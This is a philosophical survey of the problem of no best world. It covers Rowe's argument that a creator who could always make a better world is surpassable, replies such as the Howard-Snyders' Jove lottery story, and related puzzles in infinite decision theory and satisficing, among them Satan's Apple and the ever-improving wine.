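Grover's own version, from a brief note of 1988, needs only a "weak god". If God creates the world worth 50, we can imagine a lesser being who creates the world worth 51, the best its power allows. This being has done better than God. Grover doesn't claim that it would *be* better than God, so he doesn't have to infer the goodness of an agent from the goodness of an act, as Kant and Quinn do. But he has to assume that a being with limited power could create a world at all. Eric Kraemer, one of his critics, suggested that only God could create a world as good as ours. Kant's and Quinn's version has a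 similar weakness, because it needs an all-powerful rival, which is impossible if God exists necessarily and there can't be two all-powerful beings. Kraay's two-step version doesn't need a rival, because its claim is only that God himself could have been better.

Another critic, K. H. A. Esmail, suggested that above some level it might not matter which world God creates. Grover finds this puzzling if worlds improve by equal steps, because for any world there would then be others that are far better. The suggestion makes more sense if the values of worlds approach an upper limit, since a creator could gain almost nothing by choosing a better world than one already close to it. But Grover points out that the creator would then have to choose a world nearly as good as any could be, which concedes most of what Leibniz wanted. Principle B, as Rowe states it, also applies even when the difference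 between worlds is small.

Grover thinks that even if every rival is impossible, theists still face the awkward question of whether the world might have been better if God had not existed. Leibniz could say no, because he believed he had proved both that God must exist and that nothing else could exist without him. Most theists today reject these proofs, and Grover infers that they can't rule the possibility out. That inference goes too far, because a theist can believe, without claiming to have a proof, that nothing could exist without God, and so that no better world could have existed without him.

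### Jove's random choice

The best-known defence of a perfect creator, from *How an Unsurpassable Being Can Create a Surpassable World* (Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder, 1994), is a story about Jove, a good, all-powerful and all-knowing being who is at first the only thing that exists. Jove wants to create a world, but he sees that for every world there is a better one. He excludes any world in which somebody's life is not worth living or some horror serves no greater good, and numbers the rest 1, 2, 3 and so on, starting with the worst. Then he builds a device that picks a number at random and creates the matching world. When he uses it, it picks 777 and creates that world.

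The Howard-Snyders see no contradiction in saying that Jove is unsurpassable even though World 777 is surpassable. To test this, they ask how another all-powerful and all-knowing being in his position could act differently, and whether doing so would make that being morally better.

A perfect being that refused to create would still be responsible for a world containing nobody else, because some world will be actual whatever it does. There is no reason to prefer that world to one full of creatures who are as happy as they could possibly be. The Howard-Snyders add, a little more contentiously, that an unsurpassable being must be loving, and that the best kind of love needs somebody else to love.

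Or it could have better luck. Juno does the same sorting and uses an exact replica of Jove's device, but her display shows 999. She has brought about more good than Jove, but neither of them controlled the number, so we can't infer that she is better. Similarly, if two gamblers make the same bet and only one wins, we can't infer that the winner is wiser.

The Howard-Snyders consider the objection that luck may affect how good people are, since we punish a drunk driver who kills a child more severely than one who gets home safely, even if only luck separates them. They reply that the first driver may have done a greater wrong and deserve a harsher punishment, but is not for that reason a worse person. If someone had assassinated Mother Teresa in 1990, she would have cared for fewer people, but she would not have been a worse person. Rowe agrees with them about Juno.

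The hard case is Thor, who deliberately creates world 888 without using the device. Creating a better world than Jove's world 777 can't by itself make Thor better than Jove, because Juno's world is better still and she is only Jove's equal. If Thor is better, it must be because of his attitude. We would think less of a parent who drew lots for a child's school than of one who compared the schools, and Jove may seem careless in the same way.

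But a parent has a short list and can finish comparing. Suppose Thor rejects 777 because 888 is better, on the principle that one shouldn't create a world if there is a better one. The same principle rules out 888, then 999, and so on, so he would never create anything. The Howard-Snyders conclude that Jove uses the device because he has recognized this, not because he doesn't care. Thor might have some other reason to choose 888, such as a liking for its waterfalls and jagged peaks, but acting on that taste doesn't make him better or more rational than Jove.

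### Thor's higher standard

Rowe replied that the Howard-Snyders had given Thor the wrong principle. Thor would accept world 888 but not world 777, whereas Jove would accept 777. Thor therefore has a higher standard, which is a reason to think him morally better. The reply has some force. Suppose two people can each help as many strangers as they like without sacrificing anything. If one would be content to help ten and the other would not stop below a thousand, most of us would think better of the second.

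In *The Real Problem of No Best World*, Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder (1996) answer by asking why Thor draws the line at 888. If he has no reason, the line is as arbitrary as Jove's number. If his reason is that 888 is better than everything below it, he has the same reason to move the line to 889. So he needs a reason that doesn't always support moving the line higher. Their examples include the principles that everyone's life should be worth living, that nobody should suffer pointlessly, and that everyone should be as happy and fulfilled as they could be. If there are only finitely many such principles, we can stipulate that Jove already sorts worlds by the most demanding of them, so Thor can't have a higher standard. The Howard-Snyders see no reason to believe that there are infinitely many. They give the same reply if Thor stops at 888 because of his compassionate nature rather than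 a principle he has adopted.

Kraay objects that we can easily construct infinitely many standards. One is "No world with fewer than a million happy creatures is acceptable", and we can replace the million with any larger number. People usually accept the no-best-world thesis because they think goods such as happy lives can increase without limit, and it would be odd if standards based on those goods had a limit.

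The Howard-Snyders could reply that these are not the standards they meant. They require a principle that it is reasonable to act on without moving to a more demanding one, and any reason to insist on a million happy creatures seems to be a reason to insist on a million and one. This would save their claim that Jove has the highest standard there is. But it would mean that nobody has a principled reason to avoid the bottom of Jove's list. A creator who looked over all the acceptable worlds and deliberately chose number 1 would have met the highest standard. Rowe returned to this case in a later exchange.

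### A fair lottery over infinitely many worlds

Under ordinary probability theory, Jove's device can't give every world the same chance of being picked. Suppose each world has chance *p*. If *p* is greater than 0, the chances of enough worlds will add up to more than 1, which is impossible. For example, if *p* is one in a million, the first two million worlds have a combined chance of 2. So *p* would have to be 0. But the standard theory also assumes countable additivity, which means that the chance of getting one of an endless list of separate outcomes is the sum of their individual chances. If each world's chance is 0, that sum is 0, but it should be 1 because the device is certain to pick some world.

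We can relax probability theory to allow a fair lottery. If we require chances to add up only for finite lists, each world can have a chance of 0 even though the device is certain to pick one. We can instead use the hyperreal numbers to give each world an infinitesimal chance, which is greater than 0 but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction.

In a fair lottery, the chance of getting a number no higher than 777 is zero or infinitesimal, and the same is true for any other number, however large. So whatever number the display shows, another push of the button would almost certainly give a higher one. If Jove could see the number before the world was created, he would have an excellent reason to push again, and the same reason after every push. A fair lottery therefore leads back to the endless series of improvements that the device was supposed to end.

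Jove could use an unfair lottery instead. Suppose he tosses a coin until it lands heads and creates the world whose number matches the number of tosses. World 1 has a chance of 1/2, world 2 a chance of 1/4 and world *n* a chance of 1/2ⁿ, so every world has some chance and the chances add up to 1. The Howard-Snyders never say that the chances are equal, and they say in a note to the story that they have not described how the device works.

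But if the chances are unequal, Jove has to choose what they are. On average, it takes 2 tosses to get one head, 4 to get two, and 6 to get three. If Juno waits for a hundred heads while Jove waits for one, she will probably get a better world, and not merely by luck, because she chose a device likely to produce one. The argument that she is just luckier applies only when both creators use the same device.

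Kraay makes the point with another rival, Odin, who sorts the worlds as Jove does, takes the number that Jove's device produces, and adds one. Odin always gets a better world than Jove. The Howard-Snyders had anticipated a similar rival, Jac, who throws out the worse half of the acceptable worlds before using the device. They reply that if Jac has a reason to do this once, he has a reason to do it again, and so on until he creates nothing. Likewise, if Odin has a reason to add one, he has a reason to add two. Kraay answers that this shows only that Odin can be surpassed too, not that he fails to surpass Jove.

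Odin's case shows that a creator's method can be surpassable even if its result is random, but it is less clear that Odin is a better being than Jove. His only advantage is that he reliably produces a better world, and the two sides disagree about whether that makes a creator better. Kraay still concludes that Jove is surpassable, arguing that Odin's better results are at least some reason to think Odin is the better being.

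If Jove knows which world each possible device would pick, choosing a device amounts to choosing a world, and Grover says that the original problem returns. The Howard-Snyders suggest that there may be no truth about what an unused device would have picked, so there would be nothing for Jove to know. But they concede that Jove might need a second device to choose the first, and a third to choose the second, unless at some point he simply picks one. They then admit that they included the device only to make the story persuasive. They say that if Jove had simply picked world 777, it would not have reflected badly on him.

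So the story doesn't need a lottery, fair or unfair. But without one, Jove can no longer say that the number was out of his control, and the comparison with Juno no longer helps. The defence then depends on the argument about Thor, that no creator has a better reason than any other for stopping where it does.

### Faults that nobody could avoid

A more direct defence of the creator is that nobody is at fault for failing to do the impossible. If there is no best world, God can't create one, and everyone in the debate agrees that this is not a fault. Kraay (2005), in *Theistic Replies to the A Priori Argument for Atheism*, describes the philosopher William Hasker's attempt to extend this point. Hasker argues that whichever world God creates, he could have created a better one. God therefore can't avoid failing to do better than he did, and a failure that is logically impossible to avoid is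 not a moral defect. Thomas Morris had earlier argued similarly that failing to do one's best shows a flaw only if doing one's best is possible.

Rowe's counterexample is a creator who surveys an endless series of ever better good worlds and deliberately creates the least good one. This creator also had no best world to choose, so by Hasker's reasoning its choice reveals no defect, yet Rowe thinks it obvious that a better creator is possible. Kraay objects that the example doesn't show where Hasker's argument goes wrong and only shows how differently the two men see the matter. Kraay is right, but the example is still a serious problem for Hasker, because his reasoning implies that a creator could choose any world without revealing a defect, as long as the only complaint was that a better one was available.

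Kraay thinks Hasker conflates creating the best world with creating a better world than the one God created. If there is no best world, creating it is not a task at all, just as nobody can name the largest whole number. But God could still have created a better world than he did, just as anyone who has named 50 could have named 51. His inability to create a best world excuses him for not creating one, but not for failing to create a better one.

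Kierland and Swenson make the diagnosis more exact. They accept that an act can make someone imperfect only if the person could have refrained from it. But Rowe's principle has two readings:

- For each world, if a creator makes *that* world when it could have made a better one, then making that world reveals an imperfection.
- If there is *some* world or other that a creator makes when it could have made a better one, then that general fact reveals an imperfection.

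On the first reading, which is the one Rowe intends, the creator of world 50 is imperfect because it made that world, and a creator can avoid making any particular world. The second reading condemns a creator for making some world that is worse than another it could have made, which is unavoidable. Hasker's objection therefore works only against the second reading.

Almeida had defended Rowe against Hasker in another way, arguing that Hasker's objection assumes that God is possible, which is what is in dispute. Kierland and Swenson reply that the objection requires only that an all-powerful, all-knowing creator be possible, whether or not it is good. A standard of perfection applies to imperfect beings too, since otherwise nobody could fall short of it.

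They then give a stronger objection of their own. If moral perfection requires a creator to refrain from any act when a better one is available, it requires the creator to refrain from making world 1 actual, because world 2 is better, from making world 2 actual, because world 3 is better, and so on. If it requires each of these, it seems to require all of them together. But nobody can refrain from making every world actual, because even a creator that does nothing makes actual the world in which it does nothing. Perfection would then require the impossible. So, if the other assumptions are right, either making a better world isn't always a better act, or a being can do something worse than it could have done and still be perfect.

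The authors disagree about whether this works. It depends on the assumption that if you ought to do each of several things, you ought to do all of them. This is plausible in ordinary cases. If you ought to give a lecture in Kansas City at six o'clock, it can't also be true that you ought to give one in St Louis at six, because you can't do both. Kierland thinks this is plausible only because we assume that one lecture would be the better choice and is therefore the one you ought to give. On this view, that reason disappears when there is no best option, and we should accept that every choice reveals an imperfection even though the creator has to choose.

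Swenson replies that we find it hard to believe that somebody could have no acceptable option, but that an acceptable option needn't be the best. He adds that Kierland must also reject a principle that seems almost as secure as "ought implies can", namely that if perfection requires several things of someone, that person can do all of them.

Kierland has a good point against any attempt to say which options are acceptable for a perfect being. Suppose a creator can make worlds 1 to 1,000, each better than the last, and picks 777. It had a best option and didn't take it, so it is not perfect. Now suppose it can also make worlds 1,001, 1,002 and so on without end. If 777 is above whatever line we have drawn for cases without a best option, the same choice is now consistent with perfection, although the only change is that the creator has passed over more and better worlds. A defender of the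 line has to say that adding better options can excuse a choice that was inexcusable before, which isn't contradictory but is hard to believe.

### Whether the argument succeeds

Almeida concludes that Rowe has not given us a reason to believe Principle B. A true moral principle can't require the impossible, but Almeida argues that Principle B does if a perfect being is possible and would have to create some world. So before we could know that the principle is true merely by reflecting on moral perfection, we would have to know that a perfect being is impossible. Rowe can't assume that a perfect being is impossible, because that is what he is trying to prove. Almeida claims only that the case for Principle B is no stronger than the case against it, not that the principle is false.

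This verdict depends on the question that divides Kierland and Swenson. A creator can refrain from making any given world, so Principle B requires the impossible only if its separate requirements, one for each world, combine into a single requirement to refrain from making them all. If Kierland is right that they don't, Almeida's objection fails too.

Kraay finds none of the published replies to Rowe decisive, and in 2010 he concluded that the argument is a significant challenge to theism for anyone who accepts the no-best-world thesis. But he also thinks that Rowe and his allies have yet to show that their principles are true. A theist can reply that if we are more confident that an unsurpassable being is possible than that better worlds always mean better acts and better creators, we should give up one of the principles instead. She needs to show only that God is possible, not that he exists,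 but she can't simply assert that he is possible, as Kraay accuses Morris and Bruce Langtry of doing.

He also describes a fallback for theists who find Rowe's argument convincing, which is to say that God is unsurpassed rather than unsurpassable. On this view, God exists in every possible world and nobody else is ever better than him, but for any world there is another in which God is better. His goodness never falls below a certain threshold, and his power and knowledge are always complete. The view seems coherent, and it is hard to see what a creature could hold against such a God. But it abandons the traditional claim that nothing greater than God is possible, and Kraay expects most theists to reject it.

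### Ordinary agents

Hasker argues that we must ground principles about creators in what we believe about ordinary people and their actions. For people, it looks doubtful that a better act implies a better agent. Morris imagines giving five dollars when he could have given ten, to someone who doesn't need the money, when nobody expects a gift. He is not convinced that a stranger who gave ten would be a better person, even if the two were otherwise the same. Kraay agrees that a giver's goodness doesn't rise with every extra dollar, but answers that surely *some* more generous act would have shown a better character. He finds it implausible that none would when there are endlessly many better acts.

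Even if Kraay is right about this, it doesn't follow that the person who gave five dollars did anything wrong. Rowe needs to show only that a better creator is possible, not that the creator is at fault, because an unsurpassable being can't be even slightly worse than another possible being. Nobody thinks ordinary people are unsurpassable, so learning that somebody could have been better tells us very little. To criticise a person for a surpassable act, we need to find something wrong with how she chose.

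Suppose there are infinitely many hungry people, and a woman can type any whole number into a machine, once, to feed that many of them for life without giving anything up. We will think badly of her if she types 1, but probably not if she types a number with a thousand digits, although she could have fed more people by adding another digit. Kierland and Swenson report the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's view that someone whose every option has a morally better alternative can't avoid doing wrong. On that view, the woman does wrong whatever she types. But typing 1 would still show a disregard for hungry people that typing the enormous number would not. The mere availability of a better option can't explain this difference, because she has one in both cases.

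## How to choose when every option has a better one

However we judge the woman at the machine, she still has to type something. Her problem is simplest when nobody else's welfare is at stake. Suppose someone may name any whole number, once, and will then live that many more good years. Whatever number they name, a larger one would have been better, but refusing to answer gives them no extra years, which is worse than any answer above 0.

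Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, imagine God offering someone a life of any finite length. They hold that the question of which length she should choose has no answer. We can still rank her choices, since two years is better than one, and three is better than two.

The usefulness of such a ranking depends on whether the values have an upper limit. Suppose that naming *n* yields a value of *n*/(*n* + 1), which is always less than 1, instead of *n* years. If she names 999,999, a larger number would have gained her less than a millionth more. She can make the loss from stopping as small as she likes, so naming a very large number is good advice. In the original game, where every year adds as much as the one before, that advice gives almost no guidance, because she could have had a trillion more years whether she names 1 or a billion.

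Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, discusses the same game played for dollars and adopts a rule for cases in which no act is best. If the values have a supremum, an agent may choose any act within some tiny margin of it. If they have none, she may choose any act with a value above some enormous number. He notes that we could instead use decision theory only to rank the acts, without prescribing any of them, and says he prefers the rule for convenience. Where to set such thresholds is a separate problem.

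It may also seem mysterious what could cause her to say one number rather than another. Arntzenius and colleagues compare her to Buridan's ass, which stands between two equally attractive bales of hay and, if it is sensible, simply goes to one. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike the ass, she always has a reason to prefer another option.

### Leaving the number to chance

The person naming a number could use a random device, as Jove did to pick his world. Suppose she tosses a coin until it lands heads, as Jove might have done, but names 2ⁿ rather than *n* if the first head comes on toss *n*. She gets 2 years with a chance of 1/2, 4 years with a chance of 1/4, 8 years with a chance of 1/8, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected number of years, so the lottery's expected value is infinite. Every number she could name outright is finite, so if she goes by expected value,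 she should prefer the lottery to naming any number.

But the lottery always yields a finite number, and she could have named a higher one. The number is usually small, too. Half the time she gets two years, and her chance of getting more than 1,024 is only 1 in 1,024. Naming a million would beat the lottery in all but 1 case in 524,288. And if she could exchange her result for another turn, she always would, like Jove with a fair lottery, because another turn has infinite expected value.

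This lottery can also be improved by adding a year to every prize, as Odin added one to Jove's number, although both versions have infinite expected value. So even if she is right to prefer the lottery to every number, she now has to choose among lotteries that get better without end.

Infinite expected values can also make each of two tickets look better than the other. In an example from Arntzenius and colleagues, a man owns ticket A, which will pay some power of two in dollars and has infinite expected value. He can pay one cent to exchange it for ticket B. If A is worth $1, B is worth $2. Otherwise, B is worth twice as much as A with a chance of 3/7 and half as much with a chance of 4/7. If A is worth $4, for instance, B is worth 3/7 × 8 + 4/7 × 2 dollars on average, or about $4.57. Whatever A is worth, B is worth more on average, so he pays the cent. But the chances are set so that A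 is related to B exactly as B is to A. By the same reasoning, he pays another cent to change back, and he ends up with his original ticket and two cents less.

We could avoid these troubles by insisting that value has a ceiling. Arntzenius and colleagues are reluctant to, because some people seem to have coherent preferences that no scale with a ceiling can represent. Their example is Methuselah, who would give up a guaranteed dollar for any chance of extra life, however small, if the number of extra years were large enough. A ceiling also would not give the person naming a number a best option. If naming *n* wins a prize worth *n*/(*n* + 1), every lottery over these prizes has an expected value below 1, so naming some number is better than the lottery. For example, a lottery with an expected value of 0.99 is worse than naming 100.

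### Waiting for something better

Refusing to answer in the number game is an obvious mistake. When the choice is spread over time, someone can end up with the worst outcome while seeming to choose well at every step. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reproduces a puzzle that the philosopher John Pollock published in 1983. It concerns a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which improves forever. Suppose its owner will never die. Each day she can drink the wine or keep it, and each day she reasons correctly that it will taste better tomorrow, so she never drinks it. She would have done better to drink it on any day, including the first.

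Her mistake is to compare drinking the wine today with drinking it tomorrow, when she isn't going to drink it tomorrow. If she will never open the bottle later, she should open it now. But knowing this doesn't help her much. Suppose she plans to drink the wine on day 100. When that day comes, she should drink it only if she would otherwise never drink it, since any later day would be better. But if she waited, she would have the same choice on day 101, and the same reason to drink it then rather than never. So on day 100 she should wait. The same argument applies to every date, so she won't carry out any plan if she always makes the best choice given what she would do later.

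She can make sure she drinks the wine if she is able to bind herself to a date, for instance by giving the bottle to someone who will open it that day whatever she says in the meantime. But she still has to pick the date, and for any date there is a later one on which the wine would be better, so she now faces the same problem as in the number game.

Arntzenius and colleagues mention a realistic puzzle like these, published by the philosopher Landesman in 1995, about a charitable trust that grows until it is spent. Suppose the fund grows 5% a year faster than the cost of helping people. After a century, it could help about 130 times as many people as at the start. In any year, the trustees would help more people by waiting another year, but if every board waits, the trust never helps anyone. Nobody has to live forever for this to happen, as long as new trustees keep replacing the old ones.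 Economists face a similar problem about societies that could keep saving forever.

The founder of the trust can bind the trustees by setting a date on which they must spend everything. The trustees could also spend part of each year's growth and keep the rest, though the argument for waiting applies to every dollar they spend. If they know that growth will eventually stop, there is a best time to spend the money, and the problem goes away.

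In a harsher example from Arntzenius and colleagues, God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. Since Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, he accepts. Each time he is about to leave Hell, God offers him two more days in Heaven for one more day in Hell. After ten deals he has spent ten days in Hell and is owed twenty in Heaven, which would be a good bargain if he stopped there. But he accepts every deal, so he stays in Hell forever. According to Arntzenius and colleagues, he goes wrong by judging each deal without considering which later deals he will accept. They add that we can't tell which deals he should accept, because the story leaves out whether God would repeat the offer after a refusal.

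*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* (Bartha, Barker and Hájek, 2014) describes the structure that such cases share. A series of choices, each of which looks reasonable, converges on a final choice whose value is far below the level the earlier values were approaching. Upper semicontinuity rules out this sudden drop in the limit.

### Satan's Apple

Arntzenius and colleagues devised Satan's Apple to show that even someone who thinks ahead can end up with a bad outcome. In Meacham's version, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, of size 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. He offers them to Eve one at a time, at shorter and shorter intervals, and finishes within two minutes. Each piece is worth as much to her as its size. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, and the expulsion has a value of −10. She would get 0 by taking none, 1,023/1,024 by taking only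 the first ten, and 1 − 10 = −9 by taking them all.

Satan argues that Eve should take the first piece whatever else she does. If she takes only finitely many of the others, the first piece gives her an extra 1/2 without any penalty. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she will be expelled anyway and might as well have the extra 1/2. He makes the same argument for every other piece, so Eve takes them all.

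Suppose first that Eve has to decide about all the pieces at once. Satan infers that she should take them all because each piece would improve any selection without it. Arntzenius and colleagues reject this inference and explain its appeal with the example of choosing an outfit from a finite wardrobe. If one pair of trousers goes better than the others with everything, the best outfit must include it, since we could improve any outfit without it by changing the trousers. This reasoning assumes that there is a best outfit, but Eve has no best selection of pieces. She should take some large finite number. This is the number game with a ceiling, because the first *n* pieces are worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ.

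A series of bets discussed in the same paper shows that a collection of good offers can be bad even without a penalty like expulsion. Someone tosses a coin until it lands tails. The first bet pays $3 if tails comes up on the first toss and loses $1 if it never comes up. The second loses $4 if tails comes up on the first toss and pays $9 if it first comes up on the second. The third loses $10 if tails first comes up on the second toss and pays $21 if it first comes up on the third, and so on. Each bet is favourable; the second, for example, has an expected gain of 9/4 − 4/2 dollars, or 25 cents. But anyone who takes them all is certain to lose a dollar. If tails comes up on the first toss, they win $3 and lose $4. If it first comes up on the second, they win $9 and lose $10, and the pattern continues for later tosses. If it never comes up, they lose $1 on the first bet.

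If Eve decides about one piece at a time, what she should do depends on how each choice affects the later ones. If she can bind herself to take the first million pieces and no more, she can do very well. If she believes that taking the first piece would lead her to take all the others, and refusing it would lead her to refuse them all, she should refuse it. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that if she is sure none of her choices will influence any other, she is rationally required to take every piece, even though she can see that she will be expelled. She could resolve to stop after a million, but when Satan offered her the next piece, she would have the same reason to take it as before.

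Arntzenius and colleagues try to make this conclusion easier to accept by giving Eve's decisions to an endless line of advisors, each in a separate cubicle and deciding about one piece. Advisor 37 wants only what is best for Eve and can't affect what the others decide. Whatever they decide, she gets more apple if he takes piece 37, so he should take it. He might think that the others probably reason as he does, so his refusing would be evidence that they refuse too. Evidential decision theorists, who evaluate acts partly by what they are evidence for, would count this as a reason to refuse. Arntzenius and colleagues don't, because they count only what an act causes.

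The stipulation that Eve's choices don't influence one another is odd for a single person, since most people are more likely to do something if they have decided to do it. But a moderately firm decision isn't enough. Arntzenius and colleagues credit the philosopher Jamie Dreier with the point that even a tiny chance of relapse would be too much. If Eve has an independent 1 in 10 million chance of taking each later piece despite her resolution, she is practically certain to take infinitely many.

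Eve might also escape by taking one piece a day forever, if Satan will wait, because there would never be a day on which she had taken infinitely many. Rubio (2017), in *God Meets Satan's Apple*, points out that this is not a general solution, and gives an example from Bartha and colleagues. Saint Peter will let you spend as many days in heaven as you like, but for each day you must first make a mark in a notebook in hell. You can make as many marks as you like, but if you keep adding them forever, you never leave hell.

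### Judging whole plans

Arntzenius and colleagues reject the idea that Eve should judge whole plans, even though her trouble seems to come from judging one piece at a time. They argue that people make particular decisions at particular times, so if each of Eve's choices is rational, decision theory gives no further grounds for criticizing her. A norm that applied only to the whole sequence would not motivate her at any point in it. They attribute her misfortune to an inability to bind herself, which they do not consider a form of irrationality.

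Meacham objects that this defense changes the case, because an Eve who can bind herself has options that the original Eve lacks. Her doing well in a different situation doesn't justify a theory that leads her to disaster in this one. If every theory led her to disaster unless she could bind herself, that would hardly count against any of them, but some theories don't. Meacham describes one on which an agent uses the beliefs and values she started with to compare whole strategies, then performs the act that belongs to the best one, so that in effect she does what she would have bound herself to do.

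Meacham is right that some people's ability to bind themselves doesn't excuse a theory's advice to people who can't. But under his alternative, if Eve follows a plan to take a million pieces, she must refuse the next one even though she is certain that taking it would do her good and have no effect on her later choices. His theory also requires her to follow the best strategy, and there isn't one, so it needs something like his rule for acts that come close enough to the supremum.

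The disagreement is clearest when no single step matters. In a case from Arntzenius and colleagues, Fred must say "0" or "1" on each of infinitely many occasions, and he wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent each time. He always says "0" and wins nothing. Someone who judges whole plans can say that his sequence of answers was irrational, though no single answer was. Arntzenius and colleagues fault Fred only if, at the start, he could have formed an intention to say "1" that would have made winning more likely. His mistake would then be failing to form that intention at that time.

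### Forbidding whatever can be improved on

The steps in these examples all look sound because of the principle that we should never choose an option when a better one is available. In the number game, this principle forbids every answer, as well as refusing to answer. A weaker principle, which Rubio takes from Bartha and colleagues, forbids an act if some alternative belongs to a better plan than any plan that includes the act. If Eve refuses the first piece, she can get only less than half the apple without being expelled. Taking only the first two pieces would give her three quarters, so she may not refuse the first. If she refuses the second, she can get only less than three quarters, but taking only the first three would give her seven eighths. Even this weaker principle therefore forbids her to refuse any piece, so she takes them all and is expelled.

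Someone could keep the original principle and accept that the person naming a number is in a dilemma, in which whatever she does is wrong. This is Zimmerman's view, applied to a choice that affects only her. Somebody who has made two incompatible promises may also be unable to avoid doing wrong, so the view isn't absurd. But the promiser can keep one promise by breaking the other, whereas every number violates the same requirement. If naming 1 and naming a billion are both wrong, the person choosing also needs to know which is worse. A defender of the dilemma can say that naming 1 is worse, but then only the ranking guides her, and it would guide her equally well without the claim that every answer is wrong.

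The natural alternative is that the principle fails where nobody can obey it. Kraay and colleagues attribute an early version of this response to Schlesinger, who argued that God can't sensibly have a duty to make creatures as happy as possible if their happiness has no limit. Almeida argues similarly about rational choice. If rationality always required the better option, Thor would keep exchanging each world for the next and never create one. Almeida holds that a perfectly rational agent meets every requirement of rationality, and that it must be possible to meet them all together. He therefore rejects the requirement always to choose the better option.

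The appeal to impossibility has the same weakness here as in Hasker's reply to Rowe, because the person choosing can avoid naming any given number. A better response may be that the principle was never true without restriction. We believe it because it leads us to a maximal option in familiar cases, and we can keep it for cases where there is one. The restricted principle doesn't forbid every answer, but it gives no reason not to name 1.

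### The paradox of creation

Giving up the principle may not be enough to avoid the dilemma, because Rubio derives it from two much weaker norms. One, which he calls No Worst, forbids choosing the worst available option if there is any alternative. The other, which comes from Sen, is that an acceptable option remains acceptable when we remove some of the others. Suppose the person naming a number must name 50 or more. No Worst forbids her to name 50, since it is now the worst option. But if 50 were acceptable in the full game, then by Sen's norm it would still be acceptable after we removed the numbers from 1 to 49. So 50 isn't acceptable in the full game either. The same reasoning applies to every other number, so every answer is forbidden.

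Rubio credits this form of the argument to David Black and applies it to worlds. On the classical view, a world is possible only if God could have created it, and God can't do anything irrational or immoral. So if every choice of world is irrational or immoral, no world is possible, which can't be right because one exists. Rubio thinks the argument still works if God leaves some matters to chance, because God would then be choosing among plans, each of which could also have a better alternative.

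To escape the dilemma, we have to reject one of the two norms. If we reject Sen's, we must say that naming 50 is wrong when it is the lowest number allowed, but acceptable when she may also name 1. It is hard to see how a worse option that she doesn't take could make naming 50 acceptable. Rubio defends No Worst by arguing that there is less reason to choose the worst option than any other, because it has the least value in itself and is the only option that isn't better than another. This is persuasive when the options are few, but less so in an endless series. If she must name at least a trillion, it would be strange to forbid naming a trillion but allow a trillion and one merely because the latter is better than a single alternative. No Worst seems the easier norm to give up, at least when there is no best option.

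Rubio keeps this norm for creatures but exempts God. He follows the philosopher Marilyn McCord Adams, who held that God is so much greater than creatures that he has no obligations to them. On this view, God can still act for reasons, but no norm forbids him to create any world, however bad. Most theists will find this hard to accept, and it doesn't help the person naming a number, who is not exempt.

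Gordon (2023), in *Theism and Secular Modality*, replies to another version of Rubio's argument, which removes worlds one at a time. Suppose it would be wrong for God to create world 50. Then it would also be wrong to create any worse world. A perfect being can't do wrong, so these worlds are impossible, and Rubio infers that God doesn't have the option of creating them. World 51 is now the worst he can create, so No Worst forbids it, and the argument continues upwards until no worlds are left. Gordon adds that if there were a best world, the same steps would leave it as the only possible one.

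Gordon answers that God can have the power to do something that is impossible for him to do. If pressing a button would kill a child on life support, a perfect being would never press it, but a God who was unable to press a button that a small child could press would be strangely weak. Similarly, Gordon argues, God can have the power to create world 50 even though it is impossible that he creates it. World 50 then remains available, so world 51 is not the worst available option and the argument can't go on to remove it. This is a good reply to the version that removes worlds one at a time, if we accept that someone can have the power to do what is impossible for them to do. Black's version doesn't assume that any option is unavailable because God could not possibly choose it, so a theist who accepts Gordon's reply must still reject No Worst or Sen's principle.

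## Satisficing and the choice of a threshold

Satisficing means choosing an option because it is good enough, rather than because it is best. A person naming a number of extra years can't name the best number, but she can name one that is good enough. A threshold for "good enough" would give her a permissible choice and explain why she shouldn't name 1. But it is hard to say where the threshold lies and why.

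Herbert Simon introduced satisficing into economics in the 1950s. As Kraay (2013) explains in *Can God Satisfice?*, Simon was thinking of people who can't list every outcome of an action, value each one and work out its probability. They can only sort outcomes roughly into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and take any satisfactory one. The person naming a number doesn't have this problem, because she knows all her options and how they rank. She needs a defence of what some philosophers call "genuine satisficing", the more controversial practice of taking a good enough option while knowing that a better one is available.

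### Three kinds of threshold

A threshold can be a fixed level of value, such as a thousand years, or a level within some small distance of the supremum. Mathematicians call an option that close "epsilon-optimal", after the Greek letter that usually stands for the distance. Tucker mentions a similar standard in *Satisficing and Motivated Submaximization (in the Philosophy of Religion)*, on which an option must be at least 90% as good as the best one. A figure like 90% can also be used just to describe how good a future is, without implying that anyone may stop there. The threshold can also depend on what would have to be given up to get more.

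Suppose first that naming *n* is worth *n*/(*n* + 1), so the values approach 1 without reaching it. A fixed threshold of 0.9 permits 9 and every number above it. A threshold of 1 or higher permits nothing, so a fixed threshold works only if it lies below the supremum. A threshold can also be set relative to the supremum. For example, requiring a value within 0.001 of it permits 999 and every number above it. If the supremum is finite, a threshold of this kind always permits something, however small the distance, because if no option lay within that distance, a lower number would also be an upper bound.

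Now suppose that each step up also reduces the total value by 0.0001. Moving from *n* to *n* + 1 adds 1/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)), which is 1/9,900 for the step from 98 to 99 and 1/10,100 for the next step. She should therefore go up to 99 and stop. Once we subtract these reductions, 99 is the best option, so she hasn't settled for less.

If naming *n* is worth *n*, there is no finite supremum to be close to. Calling the supremum infinite doesn't help, since no finite number is close to infinity or at least 90% of it. A penalty for each step gives the player a reason to stop only if it eventually is at least as large as the gain from that step. If the penalty is 0.0001 per step, every step has a net gain of 0.9999, so she should never stop. If the penalty for the *n*th step is *n*/100 instead, the hundredth step gains nothing and every later one makes things worse. But the original game has no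 penalty for naming a larger number.

She can still meet a fixed threshold of a thousand years. But if she stops there, she gives up far more than she gains, whereas someone who stops near a ceiling gives up only a small fraction of what was possible. Meacham's rule is therefore better justified when it requires a value close to the supremum than when there is no supremum and it requires an enormous value.

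Even if value has an upper bound, falling short of it by a small fraction can be a large loss. If the supremum is worth a million civilisations like ours, falling short by 0.1% loses the value of a thousand of them.

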